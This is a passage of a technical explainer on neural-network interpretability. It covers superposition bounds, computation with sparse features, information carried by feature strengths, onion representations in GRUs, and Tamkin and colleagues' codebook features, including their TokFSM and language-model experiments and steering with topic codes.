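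This is consistent with the triangle. Rounding removes any error smaller than half the gap between off and on, so total interference can reach almost 1/2 without causing a mistake. As k grows, that total is split among more features, so each can contribute only about 1/(2k). The same is true of features with free strengths, except that the total they can tolerate is smaller. On-or-off features therefore need fewer dimensions by a constant factor, but the number they need grows with k in the same way.

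The constant can be large. With a million features and k = 10, the random codebook above needs about 22,000 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5, which is enough for on-or-off features. It needs about 2.2 million to read strengths to within 0.05. That is more than one dimension per feature, so superposition would gain nothing. A better codebook might need fewer dimensions, but the hundredfold difference in how many this one needs to guarantee each accuracy is a point in favor of on-or-off features.

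All these guarantees cover every possible combination of k features, and dropping that requirement reduces the number of dimensions needed. Hyperdimensional computing stores a set by adding up long random vectors, one for each member, which is equivalent to a sum of on-or-off codes. It counts an item as a member if the overlap between the item's vector and the sum exceeds half the vector's squared length. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) shows that decoding every set of k members correctly takes on the order of k²·log m dimensions, but decoding any one given set with high probability takes only on the order of k·log m.

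Interference between random codes partly cancels, so a layer needs far fewer dimensions if a small chance of error is acceptable. In d dimensions, two random codes typically overlap by about 1/√d. When k features are on, their overlaps add up to about k/√d in the worst case, but only about √(k/d) when the signs are random. With a million features and a given 10 of them on, about 1,500 dimensions are enough to keep the chance of any absent feature reading above 1/2 under 1%. With 100 on, about 15,000 are enough. Guaranteeing that no absent feature reads above 1/2 for any combination would take 22,000 dimensions for 10 features and 2.2 million for 100.

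A language model can probably work well even if it misreads a few rare combinations, so the lower figures seem more relevant. But those figures depend on the codes being random relative to which features occur together. If features that often occur together have codes that overlap in the same direction, their interference does not cancel. Training could just as well move those codes apart, so that they interfere less than random codes would.

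### Why computing is harder than storing

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored, such as "month name in French text" from "month name" and "French text". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), using Boolean features, which are either 0 or 1. At most k features are on at once, and the activation vector is the sum of their codes, exactly as in the sum-of-points view.

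Hänni and colleagues point out that being able to read each feature with a threshold is not always enough to compute with them. Suppose an activation vector has two entries between −1 and 1, and a feature counts as present when its entry is above 0. A threshold reads each feature perfectly. But no single layer, however wide, can turn these entries into a reading that is always close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and a layer's outputs can't change arbitrarily fast there. A threshold on those outputs can still work, although the paper claims otherwise. The smaller of the two entries is above 0 exactly when both features are present, and a weighted sum of three neurons can compute it. Still, interference in later layers can easily drown out a reading that is only just above 0. Hänni and colleagues therefore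 require every reading to be within ε of 0 or 1. Two neurons are then enough to combine two features, if ε is small. The triangle's adjusted readings, which are off by at most 1/3, show the kind of gap that on-or-off features can leave around a threshold.

The main task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is whether both are on. One neuron can do this for a single pair, because ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. A solution that uses fewer neurons connects each one to a random subset of the features, so that it outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

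Suppose 50 neurons read both "month name" and "French text", and two of them also read "question". If the text is French and contains a month name, all 50 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If the text is also a question, those two neurons output 2 and the average rises to 1.04. If only "month name" and "question" are on, those two neurons output 1, the rest output 0, and the average is 0.04. The approach depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few inputs are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that a network can then reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

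If each input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, every reading starts with an error, so the layer has to be wider. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about √m is enough for one layer, although their abstract gives the weaker bound of m^(2/3). For a million features, these widths are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, and both are far smaller than the number of pairs, 500 billion.

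Even a layer with random weights represents all these ANDs if it is wide enough. A researcher may therefore find a linear readout that detects "month name in French text" in a layer, even though the network never uses that feature. Being able to read a feature from a layer is thus weak evidence that the network uses it.

Over many layers, small errors become a problem. Each layer computes with the previous layer's slightly wrong readings, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that round. In its simplest form, the rounding function is

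round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This function returns 0 for inputs up to 1/3 and 1 for inputs from 2/3 upwards. It turns the triangle's adjusted readings into exact zeros and ones, as long as at most two features are on. Even a wide layer has too few neurons to round every feature separately, so the network writes each active feature into a small random set of neurons and rounds the neurons' values. This fails if too much interference builds up in a neuron or if three or more active features share it.

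With these layers, a network of width d can carry out long computations on about d^1.5 features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues think the true limit is probably around d². For 1,000 neurons, d^1.5 is about 32,000 and d² is a million, both far below the exponential number of features that a layer can merely store. A limit near d² makes sense because a layer with d inputs and d outputs has only d² weights to specify what happens to every feature. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which claims the first lower bounds for such computation, also relates the number of features a network computes to how many parameters it has.

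The best argument in this area for features as points is that rounding works only if there are fixed values to round to. If a feature's strength could vary freely, the same function would turn 0.3 into 0 and 0.4 into 0.2. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that real networks correct errors: Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2023 that small changes to activation vectors in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, often barely changed its output. But a network could also ignore small changes without having on-or-off features. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that real features may take more than two values or may not be sparse.

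### A spiky activation space

Requiring that only a few features be active also limits which activation vectors a network should produce. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and eight codes, and strengths can take any positive value. With one active feature, the allowed vectors form eight rays from the origin. With two, they form flat wedges between pairs of rays, with empty space between the wedges. They can fill solid regions only when three features are active. In a real layer, k is probably much larger than 1 but much smaller than d, so the allowed vectors should form an enormous number of thin slices, leaving almost all of the space empty.

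If features are either on or off, each slice contains only separate points. Choosing 10 of a million codes gives about 3 × 10^53 points, but together they have no volume. Noise would spread each point into a small cloud, and letting the number of active features vary would add points made from more or fewer codes.

On either view, moving from one allowed vector to another usually leaves the allowed set. For example, the vector halfway between v1 + v2 and v3 + v4 contains four codes at half strength, which is too many if at most two features can be active.

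In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. In this picture, the added vector will usually move the activation into empty space unless that vector is a combination of codes that are already active. The network's response there may reveal little about how it normally works.

If a feature is usually absent, a linear readout for it should usually return only small interference noise. But readouts that researchers train to detect a concept often give sizeable scores on most tokens. These readouts may mix several features. It may also be that many features are not sparse, in which case the spikes would be much less sharp.

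Peng and colleagues offer some evidence for an underlying set of codes. They prove that if a sparse codebook describes every activation vector exactly, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, then any smaller codebook that does the same must sometimes use at least twice as many codes at once. They also predict that many features found by small sparse autoencoders should persist in all larger ones, rather than split as is usually expected. In two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the codes in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 codes. This makes the codes look less like a product of dictionary size, although shared patterns in the training text could also help keep them stable.

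Their uniqueness theorem does not apply to features as points. It requires the vectors that use a given set of k codes to vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. With on-or-off features, only one vector uses exactly those k codes, and a single vector always fits on a line. Free strengths make features harder to read with a threshold, but they also provide the variation this theorem needs to identify the codes.

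## What can a feature's strength hide?

A feature's strength is a number, and one number can encode several facts. Tamkin and colleagues based their case against features as directions on this, in the same appendix that names the two views. They first pointed out that a single line through activation space can hold more than one feature. In the smallest case of superposition, for example, the two features have codes 1 and −1 and share a line, and the next layer can separate them with weights of 1 and −1 and a ReLU.

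One side of the line can also hold several features. In Tamkin and colleagues' example, x is the position along the line, and the next layer computes the scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. It then applies softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the highest score the largest share. The first two scores are equal at x = 1 and the last two at x = 2, so the largest share shows whether x is low, medium or high:

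| Position x | Scores | Softmax shares | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −4.5 | 0.62, 0.38, 0.00 | low |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 | medium |
| 3 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 | high |

Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the medium share at x = 1.5 from 0.55 to 0.99, and adding more scores could divide the line into more bands. But features can share a line this way only if they never occur together. For example, if a month name adds 0.5 to x and a question adds 1.5, a month name in a question gives x = 2, which is on the border between medium and high.

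The objection about signs does not apply to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because its ReLU rules out negative strengths. It therefore needs separate codes for opposite features, v and −v. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) consider this a defect, since it splits a contrast such as male and female into two codes. Their autoencoder keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. In sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of its codes had a positive strength for "man" and a negative one for "woman".

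The two sides of a component need not have an obvious connection like the one between "man" and "woman". *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) shows a component with "world", "global" and "international" on one side and "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. It is also unclear how much negative strengths help. Zhu and colleagues found that negative strengths made the rebuilt activation vectors more accurate in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite for a small language model and an image model, and suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

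### What does a strength of 0.52 mean?

Suppose the code for "French text" has a strength of 0.52. Tamkin and colleagues ask whether the feature is then present. We cannot tell from the number alone, because doubling a code's length and halving its strength gives the same activation vector. Giving every code length 1 fixes the scale, but two codes with equal strengths can still have different effects, because the next layer may weight one a hundred times more heavily than the other.

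Ranking a feature's strength against its strength on other inputs doesn't help much if the feature is rare. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training text. Even if all of these tokens ranked in the top 10% of a readout, only 1.3% of the tokens in that group would be Arabic script.

Even on a better scale, a strength of 0.52 for a French feature could mean different things. The text might mix French and English, so that 0.52 measures how much of it is French. It might be a two-word phrase that could be French or Catalan, so that 0.52 is closer to a degree of confidence. Or it might contain no French, and the 0.52 comes from overlapping codes for accented letters. The network may not separate these cases either. If every French-looking word raises the strength a little, the same number measures both how much French there is and how much evidence there is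 for it.

In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee of Anthropic compared the features that were active when a language model read the same text in different languages. The overlap was greater for longer samples. One possible explanation was that weak, spurious activations dominated the comparison. Jermyn and Gurnee suggested that such activations could come from the model's low confidence or from imperfections in the dictionary, and a small strength looks the same in both cases.

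### Information smuggling

Tamkin and colleagues also worry that weak activations carry information that explanations of strong ones miss. They took the word "smuggle" from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who used it for the neurons of a layer and not for learned codes. Elhage and colleagues wanted each neuron to stand for one feature, so they replaced the layer's usual activation function with one that makes neurons compete:

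SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share. This preserves a large value in one neuron and shrinks a pattern spread across many. Used alone, the function made a model perform like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, brought performance back to normal.

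An example with eight neurons shows how LayerNorm can undo the suppression. One feature sets a single neuron to 4, and another sets four neurons to 1 each. All other neurons are at 0, and only one of the two features is present at a time.

| | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | 4 | 3.55 | 2.65 |
| Feature spread over four neurons | 1 each | 0.18 each | 1 each |

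After SoLU, the neuron with its own feature is 19 times as active as the neurons that share one. LayerNorm reduces this ratio to less than three and gives the two vectors the same length. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature is easy to dismiss as noise, but the rest of the model received the activations after LayerNorm.

One researcher checked whether this was happening by sorting about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one neuron. The recovery in performance is also only circumstantial evidence, because LayerNorm can improve training for other reasons, and the researchers had originally added it to improve training.

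In blinded tests on models of up to 40 layers, evaluators judged each neuron by the texts that activated it most. The new function raised the share of neurons for which they quickly found a plausible interpretation from about 35% to 60%. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

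For learned codes, smuggling can be defined without requiring the activations to be weak. For a given token, let Z be the active codes together with their strengths. Let M be a list of yes-or-no answers, one per code, to the question of whether the input has the property in that code's description. Let Y be what the later layers compute, such as the next token. Then

smuggled information = H(Y | M) − H(Y | M, Z)

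H(Y | M), the conditional entropy of Y given M, is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, for someone who knows only which described properties are present. H(Y | M, Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the codes and strengths. The difference cannot exceed H(Z | M), which is all the information the codes and strengths carry beyond their descriptions, whether or not later layers use it.

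Suppose the code for "French text" has a strength of 0.4 for Canadian French and 0.7 for European French, and the two are equally common. Suppose also that a later layer uses the difference to choose between two spellings. Someone who knows only that the text is French still needs one more bit to predict the choice, and the strength provides it. If the code's description mentioned the two levels and M recorded which kind of French the text was, the smuggled information would be zero. The amount of smuggled information therefore depends on the explanation as well as the network.

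Some of the hidden information may come from which codes are active, and the rest from their strengths. Holding the strengths constant removes only the information they carry, since a code that is either on or off can still have several meanings.

The formula is adapted from one in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024). Concept bottleneck models first judge whether an input has certain named properties, or concepts, and then predict a label from those judgments. The judgments can be hard (yes or no) or soft (probabilities). *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes soft judgments as a projection of the data that preserves some structure that the label predictor can exploit.

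Ragkousis and Parbhoo look for this leakage by first sorting the inputs with a decision tree that uses only true yes-or-no concepts. They then test whether the group at the end of a branch can be divided further using probabilities for the concepts on that branch. All inputs in the group have the same answers to those concepts, so any improvement in predicting the label must come from the extra detail in the probabilities.

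A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't fully explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the label a model's predicted concepts contain than the concepts' true values do. The difference was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image itself, so little extra information has to pass through its concepts. Similarly, a language model can appear to leak little information through a layer's codes if that information reaches later layers by another route.

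Smuggling is harder to measure in a language model, because nobody knows the true meanings of the thousands of learned codes. Researchers usually describe a code after looking at examples, and if they look only at the strongest activations, their descriptions leave out the weak ones.

### Exact zeros and free strengths

Tamkin and colleagues contrast the "hard sparsity" of codebook features, where inactive codes contribute exactly nothing, with the "soft sparsity" of autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of strengths. This penalty does not force the remaining strengths to be exactly zero, so a network could hide information in many small ones. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the autoencoder's ReLU sets every negative value to exactly zero, but its codes can still have small positive strengths, such as 0.01.

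Two designs from 2024 are stricter. *ESSI* (2026) credits JumpReLU to Rajamanoharan and colleagues and TopK to Gao and colleagues. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The rules give different strengths for four codes with initial values of 3, 0.52, 0.1 and −2:

| Rule | Strengths |
|---|---|
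| ReLU after subtracting 0.3 | 2.7, 0.22, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 | 3, 0.52, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 3, 0.52, 0.1, 0 |
| On or off, k = 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Zhu and colleagues show that each of the first three rules corresponds to a different penalty. A penalty on the sum of strengths lowers every active strength by the same amount, which is why 3 becomes 2.7. JumpReLU corresponds to a fixed penalty λ for each active code. Dropping a value u adds u²/2 to the reconstruction error, so keeping it reduces the total of error and penalty only if u is above √(2λ). Shrinking a value that is kept would not reduce the penalty, so its strength is left unchanged. TopK corresponds to a strict limit on the number of active codes, with no penalty below the limit.

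JumpReLU and TopK both answer the complaint about soft sparsity because they set inactive codes to exactly zero, so an inactive code's strength can't carry information. JumpReLU also rules out strengths between zero and its threshold, but TopK can let small values through. For example, if only two features are present and k is 3, the third place can go to a code with a value of 0.1. An on-or-off rule with the same k would turn that 0.1 into a 1.

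Neither design restricts the strengths of active codes, so those strengths can carry a lot of information. Miller and colleagues used 20 active codes from a dictionary of 65,536, and the choice of codes can convey at most about 259 bits. If later layers can distinguish 16 levels of each strength, the strengths can convey up to 80 more bits. Experiments that replace each strength with either zero or a single fixed value test how much of this capacity a network uses.

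### When scale carries the meaning

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a clear case of a network using magnitude to separate features. They trained GRUs, which read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The state vector has to store the whole sequence. The smallest networks stored it by adding the same vector for a token wherever it occurred, scaled differently for each position.

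For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and give the first three positions the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part of this vector is A, which gives the first token. Subtracting A leaves (0.01, 0.1), which is mostly B, and subtracting 0.1·B leaves 0.01·A. A GRU can do this because it receives each token it produces as its next input and can remove that token from its state. Csordás and colleagues call such states "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

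If the sequence in this example had ended in B instead of A, the result would have been (1, 0.11). The strength of A would then be 1 rather than 1.01, and one can tell the last token from this 1% difference. Someone who read the strength as the intensity of A would probably ignore the difference. The scales also preserve the order of the tokens, which a plain sum of codes loses.

To test whether the networks really worked this way, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual tokens in the state vector and checked whether the GRU then repeated the edited sequence. They compared edits based on different theories of how the network stores tokens:

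| What the edit assumes | 64 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| A different scale for each position | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Only the scale-based edit worked in the 64-dimensional networks. Its success alone does not prove that a network uses onions, because it also worked in large networks, which had separate dimensions for each position. The edit learns different scales for different dimensions, so it can imitate other arrangements. The failure of the other edits in the small networks is better evidence, as is the failure of linear and nonlinear readouts that tried to recover the whole sequence at once. A readout that peeled off one token at a time was about 98% accurate.

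Csordás and colleagues think the small networks use scale because they are short of space. Giving each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. The researchers did not test transformers, and an onion suits tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order better than tasks that may need any item at any time.

Lee and colleagues list the result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all features as linear directions. The result fits features as points surprisingly well, because "A in second place" can be one code, (0.1, 0), which the network adds or leaves out, and "A in first place" can be another, ten times longer. But such codes would be hard to find with Tamkin and colleagues' method, which chooses codes by cosine similarity. That measure ignores length,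 so it is the same for both.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different concepts tended to put the same neuron in a language model in different ranges of activation. They defined a concept's range as the neuron's mean activation for that concept, plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They then tried to erase the concept by zeroing neurons only when their activations fell within this range, and compared this with always zeroing the same neurons.

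In a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news by topic, erasing a topic reduced accuracy on it by 87 percentage points with whole neurons and 85 with ranges. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 16 points with whole neurons but only 6 with ranges. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the erased topic fell by about 93 points with either method, while accuracy on the others fell by 66 points with whole neurons and 48 with ranges. The ranges therefore separated topics somewhat, but still overlapped a great deal in Llama.

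A neuron can take different values for different features even when each feature has its own code and a fixed strength. In the toy layer from the first section, "month name" sets the first neuron to 1 and "question" sets it to 0.6. Separate ranges in a neuron therefore do not show that a single code's strength carries several features. Haider and colleagues got more relevant evidence by also trying their method on the codes of sparse autoencoders. Erasing only a range of strengths damaged the target concept about as much as removing the codes entirely, and harmed other concepts less. Some of these codes evidently served more than one concept, at strengths that were at least partly distinct.

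Studies of whole activation vectors report mixed results about magnitude. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that in Pythia language models, direction mostly governed where attention went, while magnitude affected how intensely later parts of the model processed the information. Magnitude also seemed to encode how deeply a word was nested in the grammar of its sentence. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis for models with standard LayerNorm. By contrast, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that linear readouts recognised concepts almost as well after every activation vector was scaled to length 1, and that readouts given only the original length did little better than chance.

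This second result is weaker evidence about the strengths of individual codes than it may seem, because scaling a whole vector multiplies all its strengths by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. The onion vectors (1.01, 0.1) and (1, 0.11) still point in slightly different directions after scaling, so the last token can still be identified.

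## How do codebook features work, and what did they show?

If a feature's strength can hide information, one remedy is to build a network whose codes have no adjustable strength. Tamkin and colleagues did this by adding codebooks to trained transformers and then training the models further. They borrowed the basic step from vector quantization, a signal-processing technique that compresses data by replacing each vector with an entry from a learned list.

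### From an activation vector to a sum of codes

A codebook receives an activation vector a and compares it with each of its m codes by cosine similarity:

sim(a, vi) = (a·vi) / (|a|·|vi|)

It keeps the k most similar codes, adds them up with a strength of 1 each, and passes on the sum in place of a. With k = 2, the toy codebook from the first section would treat four activation vectors as follows:

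| Activation vector | Similarity to "month name" | Similarity to "French text" | Similarity to "question" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.9) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.93 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (3, 1.8) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.93 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.75 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | (1.6, 0.8) or (0.6, 1.8) |

The vector (1.5, 0.9) is close to the point for a month name in a question, and the codebook moves it to exactly that point. Doubling the vector's length makes no difference, because cosine similarity ignores length. The vector (1, 0.2) stands for a month name in text with an occasional French word, but k is fixed, so the codebook must add a second code at full strength, and it picks "question". The codebook also gets (1, 1) wrong. That vector is the sum of "month name" and "French text", but "question" scores highest, as it did for a linear readout. Training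 has to move the codes and the activation vectors until such mistakes do little harm.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) lists several other differences between codebooks and sparse autoencoders. A codebook is part of the model itself, uses the same vectors to choose codes and build the output, and has no added constants. It also selects codes by cosine similarity, while the autoencoder uses a dot product, which grows with the length of the activation vector.

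Attention in a transformer layer is divided into several heads, and Tamkin and colleagues gave each head its own codebook. They gave the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately, one codebook for its output. The heads and the MLP add their results to the residual stream, a running vector that passes from layer to layer. Applying the codebooks to these results rather than to the stream itself helps training, but it also lets information bypass any single codebook.

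### Training through a choice

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would change the loss. A tiny change in the codebook's input a usually doesn't change which k codes are chosen, so the output stays the same and the gradient for everything before the codebook is zero. The usual fix is a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back to earlier layers as if the codebook had copied its input. Among the codes, only the k chosen ones receive gradients.

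The loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ·L_MSE

L_LM is the ordinary language-model loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. L_MSE is the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and output. Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1.

The training loss includes a reconstruction term, L_MSE, because the codes often grew longer and longer during training, which cosine similarity doesn't prevent. L_MSE updates only the codes. This restriction turned out to be important, because otherwise the term could pull the activation vectors towards the codes and damage the network's abilities.

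### A task with known features

Tamkin and colleagues first tested their method on TokFSM, an artificial dataset with features they knew in advance. The dataset records the moves of a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine can move to one of ten randomly chosen successors, each equally likely. The transformer reads one digit at a time, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It must infer which state the digits form and which states can come next.

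After the second digit of a state, the useful feature is the state itself, and there are 100 states. After the first digit of the next state, it is the previous state together with the new digit. A state's ten successors start with about seven different digits on average, which gives 686 state-plus-digit features. The transformers had four layers with 128 dimensions, far too few to give each feature its own neuron.

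The clearest measure of performance is how often the transformer generates a move that the machine could make. Random guessing would achieve 10%. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15 per token (ln 10 / 2), because each move is a choice among ten and takes two tokens.

| Codebooks | Active codes (k) | Codes per codebook (m) | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
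| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Adding codebooks only to the attention heads barely reduced the model's performance. Adding them to the MLPs as well reduced it substantially with one active code (k = 1), and most of that reduction disappeared only as k increased. At k = 128, there are as many active codes as dimensions, so the codes overlap again and are harder to interpret separately.

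Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the network with k = 1 at both kinds of component. Its codes are the easiest to study, but it performs worst of the networks in the table, and more than a third of the moves it makes are impossible. The results below all describe this network.

In the last three of this network's four MLPs, they found codes for states and for state-plus-digit features. For example, one code was active on the 0 of state 40. They then tested how well each state code detected its state. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases detected. For each state, they set every neuron's threshold to match the code's recall, then picked the neuron with the highest precision. Codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons.

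The difference is large, but single neurons are a weak baseline when a network spreads each feature across many neurons. A linear readout or a sparse autoencoder would have been a stronger baseline.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether the network used the codes. They replaced the active code with the code for a different state and let the network continue from there. Averaged over 500 random transitions, changing the state codes in the MLPs moved the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes worked even better. The swaps were likely to have some effect, because with k = 1 an MLP's whole output is a single code. But the predictions changed to match the intended state, which is good evidence that the researchers had interpreted the codes correctly.

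Changing the code in just one MLP, or changing all the attention codes, had a much smaller effect. The network evidently stores the state in several MLPs, so editing the state requires finding all of them.

### When one code covers several states

A state code is pure if it is active for only one state, and a state-plus-digit code is pure if it is active for only one combination of state and digit. Purity was very high in the early layers and fell in later ones. When two states shared a code, their next-token predictions were usually much more alike than those of two random states. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network first identifies the state and then predicts the next token, for which some differences between states no longer matter.

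The number of codes in use fits this explanation. Each MLP codebook had 10,000 codes, but only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 were ever active on the evaluation data in the four layers, respectively. The attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives information only about the current digit and needs few codes. The last MLP used far too few codes to have one for each state-plus-digit feature.

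Networks that started with fewer codes ended up less accurate, which suggests that starting with more codes than the network ends up using helps training find good ones.

Merged codes are on-or-off codes with more than one meaning, like the neuron for "A or B" in an earlier section. Describing such a code as "a state with these likely successors" would give it a single meaning again. This is easy when the successors are known, but much harder in ordinary text. Some codes had no obvious use, such as one for all states beginning with 5, which have nothing else in common. That code may have been a step towards identifying the full state. Others followed no pattern that Tamkin and colleagues could find.

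TokFSM also suits a codebook with k = 1 unusually well, because the machine is never in two states at once. The experiment shows that a layer can represent many more points than it has dimensions if it represents only one at a time, but not that codebooks can separate features that occur together.

The state-plus-digit codes come closest to such a case, and there the network stored pairs. Coding the 100 states and ten digits separately would take 110 codes, while coding every pair takes 686. The earlier example of coloured shapes had the same problem.

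### Codebooks in language models

Ordinary text has many features at once, so Tamkin and colleagues used larger values of k for it. They added codebooks to a one-layer model with 21 million parameters (trained weights), which they finetuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They also used Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and finetuned it on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. The results for the larger model were:

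| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight active codes per attention head, the 410M model does about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Its average (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token falls from 9.0% to 6.5%. In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues said that accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. This model's accuracy falls by 3.8 percentage points, or 7.6% of its original value.

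Whether this drop in performance is acceptable depends on how useful the codes are. The model still writes grammatical text, which is impressive with codebooks at every layer. But the description is sparse only within each head. Each of the model's 384 heads has 8 active codes, so 3,072 codes are active for every token.

The MLP outputs were harder to represent with a few codes. Raising k helped less and less, so Tamkin and colleagues split each MLP output of 1,024 numbers into 16 groups and gave each group its own codebook. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but with 64 active codes per group, a layer again had as many active codes as dimensions. The smaller model lost less accuracy. On TinyStories, attention codebooks with k = 8 reduced it from 59.3% to 57.9%, and MLP codebooks with k = 100 did not reduce it.

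The codebooks also slowed the models down. In one test, the 410M model generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks, 4.6 with them, and 7.2 with a faster search for the most similar codes.

Some codes in the larger model had clear meanings, such as month names after a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s, or units of area. Other codes were active near the relevant word rather than on it. In the TinyStories model, a code for fighting could respond to "the" but not to "quarrel" beside it. The network may store information at one token and retrieve it later through attention, so a researcher who looks only at the word where a code is active can miss what the code means.

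Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons numerically. They picked out codes that looked simple, then wrote text patterns to match their features, such as "years beginning with 2". The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may favor the codes, although they searched every neuron for the best competitor. The comparison shows that the model has some very clear codes, but not how common they are.

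Most codes in the one-layer model had an understandable meaning. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers said that many codes in the larger model looked uninterpretable at a glance, and they hoped that more human effort or better training would help. Simple data and shallow networks, as well as the on-or-off rule, may therefore partly explain why codes in the small models had sharper meanings.

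### Steering with topic codes

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the codes affect what a language model writes. They selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some text, then kept those that seemed to follow a topic, such as football. They turned these topic codes on at every token while the model generated new text.

They did this in two ways. In the milder version, each topic code replaced the least similar active code in its head. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight active codes. The table shows the share of texts that mentioned the topic:

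| Topic | No steering | Topic codes added | All active codes replaced | Heads changed (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 8 |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 5 |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 11 |

Strikingly few heads were enough. In one example, a text that began with a war turned into a description of a computer game. The topic often appeared several words into the text, where it fitted.

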